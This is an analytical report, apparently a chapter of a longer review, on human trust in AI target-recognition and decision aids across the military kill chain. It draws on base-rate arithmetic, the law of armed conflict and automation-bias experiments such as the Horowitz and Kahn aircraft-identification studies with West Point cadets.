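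The detector flags 19 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the other 980 objects, so 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28%, are right. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 49 times as many other objects as launchers.

The officer needs the chance that a flagged object is a launcher, so the p in the formula is 28%. People easily confuse this with the 95% chance that the detector will flag a launcher.

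At 28%, another look is worthwhile. With the values used above, following up all 68 alerts gains 19 × 10 − 49 × 1 = 141 units, while attacking all 68 gives 19 × 1 − 49 × 19, a loss of 912. It therefore makes sense for an analyst to trust the detector enough to examine every alert, but a commander who trusted it enough to bomb everything it flags would be making a serious mistake.

### What a second and third check add

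Suppose a second detector of the same quality examines the 68 flagged objects and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The staff keep an object on the list only if both detectors flag it. A third detector then checks the remaining objects in the same way. The table gives averages, so it includes fractions of a launcher.

| Detectors that agree | Launchers still on the list | Other objects still on the list | Share of the list that is right | Result of attacking everything on it |
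|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 49 | 28% | −912 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 2.45 | 88% | −28.5 |
| 3 | 17.15 | 0.12 | 99% | +14.8 |

When two detectors that are each 95% accurate agree, they still fall short of the 95% threshold for an attack, while three pass it. But requiring agreement means missing more launchers. One detector misses one launcher in 20, two miss about two in 20, and three miss almost three. Those extra misses are acceptable just before an attack but not in the find phase, where a false alert does little harm and a missed launcher may never turn up again. So it makes sense to follow up any single detector's alert early in the chain and to require agreement later.

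A further check is useful only if its result could change the decision. A National Academies text on medical diagnosis gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat the patient at 76% has no reason to order the test.

The second detector is useful even though its agreement isn't enough for an attack. When it disagrees with the first, the chance that the object is a launcher falls to 2%, below the 9% needed for another look. The staff can therefore drop more than two-thirds of the alerts and save the third detector for the rest. Pauker and Kassirer also use two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Their calculation includes the test's reliability and risks. In the truck example,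 the risks might be that the enemy hears a drone or that the truck drives off during the test.

Checks take time that an urgent attack may not allow. Mayer points out that people who have to act quickly may choose not to question an AI system's data or check its confidence level, and that a second sensor is only sometimes available for verification. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same worry from a hearing in Washington in September. If the staff in the example only have time for two checks, 88% of the objects on their list are launchers, and producing the list faster doesn't change that percentage.

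When the human check happens matters too. The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the machine starts the action, the operator checks it while it is under way instead of beforehand. The check then protects the people in the tanker only if the operator finishes it while the weapon can still be called off.

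### Checks that make the same mistake

The rise from 28% to 99% depends on the detectors making independent mistakes, but real detectors often make some of the same ones. Suppose 25 of the 49 wrongly flagged objects are lorries carrying long pipes, which look like launchers from above. Adding a second or third program that analyses the same video is unlikely to remove them. Even if the second program removes all the other false alerts, about 18 launchers and 25 lorries remain, so only 42% of the list is right.

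Near the threshold for an attack, even a tiny overlap matters. If a single lorry out of the 1,000 objects gets past all three detectors, the final list has about 17 launchers and one lorry, which makes it 94% right, just under the threshold.

Separate checks can make the same mistake for several reasons. Two programs that use the same camera are both exposed to its glare and shadows. Programs from different companies may have learned from the same images, none of which showed a pipe lorry. A person who sees the label "launcher" before she sees the picture isn't a fully independent check, since the label may influence what she notices. An enemy can also cause shared mistakes on purpose, for example with a good plywood decoy that has the shape of a launcher on every camera that films it.

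Additional checks are more useful when they rely on different physical evidence. The plywood launcher has the right outline but no engine heat or radio traffic, so an infrared camera could reveal that it is fake even when five more programs analyzing the same video could not.

Officers may find it hard to tell how many independent checks they have. Software that combines many sources can show three reports of a launcher on a map when all three come from one drone's video. Separate accuracy figures don't show whether two detectors are independent, because both can be 95% accurate and make either the same mistakes or completely different ones. To find out, testers have to run the detectors on the same objects and count how often both are wrong about the same one.

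### Legal limits on an attack

An attack can be unlawful even when its expected value is positive. Law professor Charles Trumbull discusses the main rules in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Attackers may attack only combatants and military objectives. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one, and Trumbull reads the rules as prohibiting attacks when its status is in doubt. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. These rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the rules on distinguishing civilians and on excessive harm also bind it as customary law.

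According to Trumbull, the law requires reasonable judgements in good faith, based on what the attackers know or should know at the time, rather than certainty. They still have a duty to verify the target, however valuable it is. For the launcher aimed at a city, the formula would allow an attack at just over 50%. But if the staff could make another check before the launcher fired, the duty to do everything feasible would favour making it.

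Trumbull illustrates the problem with an imaginary weapon that circles over an area and dives onto armoured vehicles. It correctly identifies 99% of them but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends heavily on where the weapon flies. In a hypothetical area with two armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, it would identify about two armoured vehicles and five buses as targets.

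His remedies limit how the weapon is used and leave the recognition software unchanged. The operator could use the weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. The operator could also choose a smaller munition in towns. In the formula, flying at night lowers C, and avoiding schools raises p by removing most of the buses from the search area. The operator can set these limits only if the designers built the weapon to allow them.

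Legal duties apply to people, and Trumbull stresses that people can't delegate them to a machine. But delegating the decision to fire changes what a navy needs to know about the machine. The Royal Navy certifies equipment as "safe to operate" and separately declares that trained people will "operate safely". With a handgun, the certificate covers the gun's design and maintenance, while the soldier's training covers the judgement of when to pull the trigger. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Operating itself safely* that the two overlap once software controls the decision to fire, and they propose a way to certify that a weapon is safe to "operate itself safely". So for the engage phase, testers need evidence of how well the weapon makes the decision to fire, as well as evidence that it flies straight and explodes on time.

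### Learning from the results

Operators can't estimate p themselves unless they learn how earlier outputs turned out. In the find phase, they often learn this within minutes, at least for false alerts. After an attack, they depend on damage assessment, which is slower and can omit the fact they most need.

The Air Force describes three stages of battle damage assessment. The initial assessment covers visible damage, often relies on a single source, and typically takes one or two hours once information is available. A report normally follows within about a day. A second report adds more sources if the picture has changed significantly. The third assesses the effect on a whole system, such as an air-defence network, and typically takes weeks or months. An analyst who passes on 30 labels a day could therefore pass on several hundred more before learning that the first batch had a problem.

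Sometimes commanders can't wait for anyone to observe the damage. The doctrine then allows staff to estimate it from the weapon's known reliability and accuracy, mission reports and other data, generally for all but high-priority targets. Such an estimate may be good enough to decide whether to send another aircraft, but it isn't evidence that the software identified the target correctly. If a bomb destroys 90% of the trucks it is aimed at, the estimated chance of destruction will be 90% whether the truck was a launcher or a tanker.

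Direct observation can have the same gap. A burnt-out tanker and a burnt-out launcher both count as destroyed if staff check only whether the bomb hit. The Air Force collects data on how well its munitions worked and uses that data to improve later calculations. To learn about recognition software in the same way, staff would have to record each label the software gave, the conditions, and what the object turned out to be.

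Assessment can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. During the 1991 Gulf War, air strikes on key points cut off electricity in Iraq with little damage to the civilian power system. According to the Air Force, the coalition then destroyed many generating plants, partly because the usual measurements showed that Iraq still had a lot of generating capacity. The earlier strikes had already achieved the intended effect, and the extra destruction hampered civilian recovery after the war.

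Even if assessment were perfect, operators would need many cases to justify the trust that an attack requires. A weapon that picks the right target only 86% of the time would still make 20 correct choices in a row about once in every 20 sets of 20. To rule out an accuracy below 95% with the same confidence, operators would need to see 59 correct choices in a row. If assessment can confirm what the target was in only a quarter of strikes, that would take about 236 strikes, all under similar conditions and without a software update in between.

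Staff would still learn nothing about missed launchers from those strikes, because they assess only the objects they attacked. Where assessment is poor, operators have to rely on tests from before deployment, which are a good guide only to the extent that the test conditions resembled those of the war.

### A flight test with a changing threshold

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian study, shows how the level of trust people require can change from one phase to the next. The aircraft was a small two-seat aeroplane that can taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, with a pilot on board or on the ground. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023, produced about 200 hours of data and involved no weapons.

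Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from tests they had taken part in. They rated how much they had trusted the autopilot, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. The study uses a version of the IMPACTS model in which a person takes over when the level of trust needed rises above their actual trust.

The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and a mistake would do little damage. It rose during takeoff, as speed and the crew's workload increased, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. It fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It rose fastest and highest during landing, when the aircraft had to lose energy and touch down precisely.

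Trust grew slowly in cruising flight, because the autopilot consistently gave a smoother ride and held its path more precisely than the test pilot did. So within a single flight, trust could change with the machine's performance, while the threshold changed with the risk and difficulty of the task. Like landing, the engage phase has high stakes and leaves little room to correct a mistake.

The study measured what the crew felt, though, and some of the thresholds had little to do with safety. A pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because he was impatient with the autopilot, which accelerated and braked more gently than he would have. In some tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves, even though they knew the autopilot had finer control. A threshold based on C / (B + C) would account for the time lost to a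 slow taxi, but it wouldn't favour the pilot over a more precise autopilot just because he felt more in control.

The evidence is also thin. Five people rated their own trust afterwards, based partly on how often they had disengaged the autopilot and how tense they looked in the videos, so it is no surprise that the ratings match their behaviour. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, the company that developed the autopilot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studying trust was not the purpose of the tests, and they call for controlled experiments.

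The comparison with the kill chain has limits that better data wouldn't remove. The pilot on board shares the danger, feels the aircraft move and learns within seconds whether the landing went well. An officer in an operations centre usually faces none of the danger from a wrong label, and may wait days for the result or never learn it. The aircraft also had no enemy trying to make a lake look like a runway. A test pilot who stops trusting the autopilot late in an approach can often still take over and land, but an officer who begins to doubt the label after the bomb has dropped may be unable to stop it.

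## What happens when the machine moves from showing information to recommending action?

Software can help an officer with the hidden launcher by showing her the truck's length, engine heat and position and leaving the conclusion to her, or by recommending an action, such as "attack this launcher with the aircraft to the north". Both are decision support, since she decides either way. But people seem to cope much better with a machine's mistakes when it only shows them information, and researchers have been testing this since at least 1990.

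### Four stages of automation

The usual framework for these experiments comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a task into four stages, according to the mental work a person would otherwise do:

1. Acquiring information, such as filming a road and picking out the vehicles.
2. Analysing it, such as combining video and radar into an assessment of what a vehicle is.
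3. Choosing an action, such as picking the aircraft and the bomb.
4. Carrying out the action, such as releasing the bomb and guiding it.

Acquiring and analysing count as information automation, and choosing and acting as decision automation.

Designers can automate each stage to a different level. For decisions, researchers often use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer lists options, suggests one, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts on its own and ignores the person.

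A system can automate one stage heavily without automating the next as much. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) give the example of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It automates information acquisition, analysis and choice fairly heavily, but leaves a person in control of carrying out the action. They recommend automating information acquisition and analysis heavily where necessary, but automating decisions that involve lethal force only moderately, with a person making the final choice.

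### Stages and phases

Each of the six phases of the kill chain includes some work from all four stages, as the truck example shows. Roughly speaking, though, find, fix, track and assess are mostly acquisition and analysis, target is mostly choice, and engage is mostly action.

| Phase | Acquire | Analyse | Choose | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Film the road | Flag a vehicle that may matter | Rank the alerts | Send a drone for a closer look |
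| Fix | Collect radar and infrared data | Label and locate the vehicle | Propose the next sensor to use | Point the sensor |
| Track | Keep the truck in view | Match it from one frame to the next | Propose a handover to another drone | Steer the camera |
| Target | Retrieve the no-strike list | Estimate damage to nearby buildings | Rank targets and recommend a weapon | Send the request for approval |
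| Engage | Scan the area with the weapon's sensor | Compare the object with the target | Pick the target or the moment to fire | Release and guide the weapon |
| Assess | Photograph the site | Compare images from before and after | Recommend a second strike | Put the truck back on the target list |

A camera that steers itself is fully automated through the last stage, yet it hurts nobody. An autonomous weapon performs all four stages in the engage phase. A designer needs to know both the kill-chain phase, which mostly determines how much harm a mistake can do, and the stage of automation, which determines how much of the thinking is left to the operator.

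The label "launcher" is also hard to place. In the four-stage model it belongs to analysis, because it describes the truck without proposing an action. But to an officer with orders to destroy launchers, it comes close to a recommendation.

### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task, with help from a machine that was sometimes wrong. The machine either reported the status of a target or recommended an identification. Its errors did more damage when it made a recommendation than when it only reported status, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo.

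Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a fuller test with eighteen participants. The task simulated the "sensor-to-shooter" part of an attack, between detecting a target and firing at it. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it. They worked with four kinds of aid:

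- an information aid, which listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with details such as the distance between them
- a low-level decision aid, which put all the pairings in order of priority
- a medium-level decision aid, which showed the best three
- a high-level decision aid, which showed only the best one

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When an aid was right, participants chose more accurately, and the benefit grew as the aid did more of the deciding. Correct decision aids also significantly sped up participants' choices, and speed is the main reason armed forces want such software.

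Accuracy fell drastically when any of the three decision aids was wrong, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report no such fall with the information aid. It made little difference whether the machine showed one answer or a complete list ranked by priority, so a commander can't avoid the problem just by asking for a ranked list. Press reports include ranking targets among Maven's functions.

The damage was also greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that this is because people who rarely see a machine fail come to follow it uncritically. If so, a better machine could leave its users less able to catch the mistakes it still makes. But even the better aid in this experiment was wrong one time in five, so we can't tell how people would behave with one that fails once in a thousand.

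*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that found a similar pattern among pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended a response did more harm when wrong than the one that only located the ice.

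### Why the errors go unchecked

An operator who is given only information has to examine the evidence to judge each option. When the machine recommends an option, she can skip that work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that she may also stop thinking of options the machine hasn't offered. For example, if the software proposes three aircraft for a strike on a truck in a town, she may never consider waiting for the truck to leave.

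In studies by Bahner and colleagues, participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults and suggested repairs. Participants could check a diagnosis against other data before accepting it, and the researchers could see whether they did. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another followed it. Most of those who followed it had not checked everything they needed to, and participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were the most likely to skip the checks.

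Manzey and colleagues used a newer version of the same simulation and concluded that people can follow wrong advice in three ways. They may not open all the relevant data. They may see data that contradict the machine and decide to believe the machine anyway, a response that *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes in its definition of automation bias. Or they may look at the contradictory data without taking them in. An armed force could catch skipped checks by logging which images an analyst opened before approving a label, but the log would not show whether the analyst had taken in what the images contained.

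Time pressure probably makes all this worse. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies military decision aids, argued in 2004 that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution, and that time-critical work can strengthen this tendency. She advised against high levels of automation in military command and control because no decision aid there is likely to be perfectly reliable. She has studied how operators supervise Tomahawk missiles that they can redirect in flight, a task in which new targets may leave very little time for checking.

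### When a recommendation is still worth having

None of this makes recommendations bad on average. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks on vehicles, and 900 of the vehicles are launchers. In one version, officers see only the evidence, and in the other they also see a recommendation to attack. The figures are invented but follow the pattern in the experiments.

| | Evidence only | Recommendation |
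|---|---|---|
| Launchers the officers attack | 810 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Other vehicles the officers spare | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 890 | 922 |

The recommendation produces 32 more correct decisions. With these rates of human error, it does better whenever the machine is right more than five times in six. It would therefore score higher on a test that counted only correct decisions.

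However, officers attack 60 vehicles that aren't launchers when they see the recommendation, compared with 20 when they see only the evidence. If a wrong attack counts as 19 units of harm and a missed launcher as 1, as in the earlier example, the errors total 1,158 units with the recommendation and 470 without it. In the find phase, where a false alert does little harm, the same recommendation could easily be worth having.

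The officer's approval also stops being much of an independent check. In the table, a person reviews every attack in both versions but approves three times as many wrong attacks when they see a recommendation first.

### Results that don't fit

Manzey and colleagues found that automation bias did not depend on how much an aid automated, although they had expected more automation to produce more bias. They assigned 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system by hand or with one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault and left the response to the student. The second also listed the right actions. The third carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis and plan. Students performed better and reported less workload with automation, but those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. Automation bias appeared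 with all three aids.

This seems to contradict Rovira and colleagues, who found the damage only with decision aids, but the two experiments drew the line between information and decision in different places. Rovira's information aid listed distances and possible pairings, and participants had to draw their own conclusions. Even Manzey's simplest aid diagnosed what had gone wrong. Crocoll and Coury had counted a proposed identification as a recommendation, although it didn't include an action to take.

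One possible reading of these results is that problems start when the machine supplies any answer, not only a recommended action. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots also did worse when the system wrongly reported where the ice was, and worse still when a recommendation came with the report. If this reading is right, the label "launcher" in the fix phase carries some of the same risk as a recommendation to attack. However, none of these experiments was designed to test this reading, and they differ in other ways, including how hard it was to check the machine's answer.

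Another result points in the opposite direction. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when the automation failed completely. This would be encouraging for weapons that fire unless a supervisor objects, but Manzey and colleagues consider the result difficult to interpret, because the veto's fixed time window put participants under different time pressure and because participants improved a lot with practice. An operator would also probably have less time to veto a shot at an incoming missile than to check a faulty valve.

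### The results of 18 experiments together

In 2014 Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments, drawn from several fields, that compared degrees of automation, including those by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira. They counted either a later stage or a higher level within a stage as more automation. For each experiment they ranked the machines by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the outcome measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

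| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The correlation for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

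"Broke down" here means that the machine stopped helping and people had to do the task by hand. For example, jamming might cut off an analyst's recognition software, so she has to identify vehicles by eye for the first time in months. Wrong advice is a different kind of failure. The researchers counted the errors it caused as signs of poor awareness, so the −0.34 does not measure how often people follow bad recommendations.

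The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In that group the correlation was +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. They are a narrow basis for the often-cited rule that designers should be wary of automating the choice of action, although the experiments on wrong advice separately point the same way.

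The method also hides the size of the effects. The researchers ranked one outcome above another only if the original study found a statistically significant difference, and otherwise treated them as tied. A small but consistent effect could count as a perfect correlation, while a large effect in a small experiment could count as zero. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment on supervising several drones, one of the few in the group with a military task, was counted as zero for both normal performance and awareness.

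### Laboratory tasks and real control rooms

In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students. They had usually just learned the task and had no colleagues to consult. An operations centre has trained staff, procedures and several people looking at the same target, any of whom might question a recommendation or assume that somebody else had checked it.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the engineer David Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of constrained, artificial situations. In 2020 they reported that licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off between performance in normal conditions and performance during failures.

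This seriously challenges the lumberjack effect as a general law, but it is less of a challenge to the findings on wrong recommendations, which concern a narrower question. A nuclear crew also knows its plant well and has instruments designed to show its condition, while an analyst may be looking at a vehicle she has never seen, whose owner is trying to deceive her. The experiment most relevant to targeting would put experienced targeting staff in a realistic operations centre and give them advice that was occasionally wrong.

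### Leaving the trigger to the pilot

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) ran a weapons-release experiment that took the same twelve pilots through several steps of an attack in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct faults on a panel of lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon.

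The pilots always flew the aircraft and watched the panel themselves, but the attack was handled in one of three ways. The pilots did all of it by hand, the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them, or the computer carried out the whole attack, including the release. With full automation, the pilots still had to watch the attack because Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets the system had destroyed correctly.

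Both kinds of automation reduced errors in following the flight path. But the pilots responded faster to faults on the panel when they kept control of the weapon than when the computer fired it. Hancock had expected full automation to free more attention for the other tasks, but he had also suspected that being responsible for a weapon they couldn't control would add to the pilots' mental load. He concluded that pilots should keep control over the final release, and that their performance supports this apart from any moral or legal reasons.

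The experiment is better evidence about pilots' attention than about their ability to catch the system's mistakes. Each automated trial lasted six minutes and contained six targets, and the system chose the wrong weapon only for the last one, so each pilot saw only one failure with each kind of automation. The pilots' flying experience also ranged from under 100 hours to 5,500. Recognising a cube in the experiment is also much easier than recognising a truck under netting.

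### What these experiments say about trust

Most of this evidence concerns reliance rather than trust. Crocoll and Coury's finding concerns people's performance with wrong advice, and Hancock's concerns flying and response times. The 2014 analysis covers performance, workload and awareness, but not trust. Rovira and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust, but their findings about the four aids come from accuracy and decision times.

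Such measures don't show why people follow wrong advice, which a commander needs to know to correct the problem. Showing analysts the software's failures could help if they approve wrong labels because they overestimate it. But if the cause is having six vehicles to watch, lower trust would only make them uneasy as they kept approving wrong labels. Manzey and colleagues did track trust and automation bias together over time in a second experiment, and found that failures had a stronger effect than reliable advice. One visible mistake may therefore change an operator's behaviour more than many correct labels, at least in a simulation where mistakes harm nobody.

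None of these experiments or reviews measured trust across all six phases with the same people and the same system. Hancock's study comes closest because his pilots dealt with finding, identifying and attacking a target, but he varied how much of the attack the computer performed and did not compare trust between phases. The Canadian flight study tracked trust through the phases of a flight, but it had five participants and involved no weapons.

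The claim that operators trust machines differently along the kill chain rests on comparing separate studies of its parts. If students accept a machine's diagnosis in one experiment and officers reject a machine's recommended strike in another, the difference may be due to the phase, but it may also be due to the people, the software, the time they had or the consequences they imagined. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same operators from the first alert to the damage report, set the software's accuracy at each step, and record what the operators believed about the software and which evidence they opened.

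## How do people use machine advice when identifying a target?

In the fix phase, someone has to decide what an object is, often after software has suggested an answer. Researchers have tested members of the public and future army officers on one such decision, whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Both groups did the same task, so their results can be compared more directly than those of most studies in this field.

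### The aircraft task

In 2022, the original experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city dwellers. The details given here come from a 2023 preprint.

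Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They averaged 2.65 correct out of five, barely better than guessing.

Ten more rounds followed, in which participants had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five rounds were harder. After most answers, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification, and the participant could keep the original answer or change it. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood. The survey said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was still being tested and trained.

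Horowitz and Kahn also chose at random whether the advice was right. Half of the possible combinations of adviser and advice included wrong advice, and the combinations came up about equally often. Every adviser, including the "extensively tested" algorithm, was therefore right only about half the time, but participants didn't know this.

### Who changed their answers

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, and more often in the harder rounds. They also changed them slightly more often when the adviser was well tested, by one to two percentage points after adjustment for other differences. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser. But among advisers still in testing, people preferred the algorithm, perhaps because they expect an untrained human to make more mistakes than unfinished software.

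Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' factual knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience with it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

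However, the curve shows only how often people changed their minds, so it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one the same as a change from right to wrong. The top of the curve also represents few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was right about half the time among those with little AI background and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most.

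Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The low scorers paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was, while those with perfect scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing.

### The same task at West Point

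In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and reported the results in 2026. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more positive about its benefits, but they were more doubtful about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. This difference barely showed in the overall trust index (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public) because the index averaged beliefs about accuracy with beliefs about benefits and danger.

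The table gives the main results. The first three rows cover only the easier rounds, because in the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden and participants couldn't always check the advice by eye.

| Result | Cadets | Public | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
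| The same error, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Changed an answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% | Rounds with such an adviser, human or AI |
| Changed an answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% | Rounds with such an adviser, human or AI |

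The percentages in the last two rows should be read with some caution, because they imply that cadets changed about 6.5% of their answers overall, whereas the study's summary statistics give 14% of advised rounds. The ratio between the rates for the two kinds of adviser is probably a better guide than either percentage. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the young members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both kinds. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to either group.

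### Why 3.9% and 8.3% describe the same mistake

The adjusted figures for wrong advice are about twice the unadjusted ones. This is probably because the two calculations divide by different numbers of rounds, not because the adjustment uncovered a bigger problem.

Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The table's total of 516 is very close to that, so it seems to cover every easier round with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. If about 258 rounds had wrong advice, the cadets' 20 errors come to 7.8%. The same calculation for the public gives 143 errors in about 796 rounds, or 18%. Both rates nearly match the adjusted figures, which count only rounds with wrong advice.

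The higher figures are the useful ones for an armed force because they measure how often people follow the software when it is wrong. But they understate the risk that someone who starts with the right answer will abandon it, because in some rounds where the software was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake and had no right answer to give up.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for rejecting right advice. If the cadets received right advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, they did not switch in 229, or 89%, of those rounds. These can hardly all be rejections, because a cadet can reject right advice only after first giving a wrong answer, and cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably agreed with the algorithm from the start.

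If so, the near-identical 44.4% and 45.1% are weak evidence for or against algorithm aversion in either group. They also don't support the study's conclusion that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. A fair comparison would count only the rounds in which the adviser contradicted the participant's first answer, and measure how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice.

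### Did training calibrate the cadets' trust?

West Point had made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25, and cadets receive some training in AI. Defense One (2026) reported that this and other efforts "seemed to work", since the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken chatbot. The adviser in the experiment gave a one-line identification that participants couldn't question, so it wasn't a chatbot. But Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin leave the causal mechanism outside the scope of their study, although their conclusion suggests that education and training can reduce such biases.

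The study can't show that training caused the difference, because it surveyed neither untrained cadets nor the same cadets before their training. The two groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets were mostly men, more of them studied science or engineering, and they earned a small course credit for taking part. They all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. They also answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The researchers argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022, but accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with it.

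The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52%. A person who can identify aircraft has good reason to keep her own answer, whatever she thinks of the algorithm.

Suppose two people both believe that the algorithm is right 70% of the time. One of them identifies 77% of aircraft correctly by herself, and the other 52%. There are only two possible answers, so when the algorithm contradicts one of them, either the person or the algorithm must be right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the algorithm is the one that's right is

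- for the better identifier, (0.70 × 0.23) / (0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77) = 41%
- for the weaker one, (0.70 × 0.48) / (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52) = 68%

The first should keep her answer and the second should switch. They are sensible to rely on the algorithm differently, even though they trust it equally.

The original survey contains some evidence for this explanation. Like the cadets, members of the public with perfect practice scores changed their answers less often and took more notice of whether the algorithm had been tested, though they did not have West Point's training.

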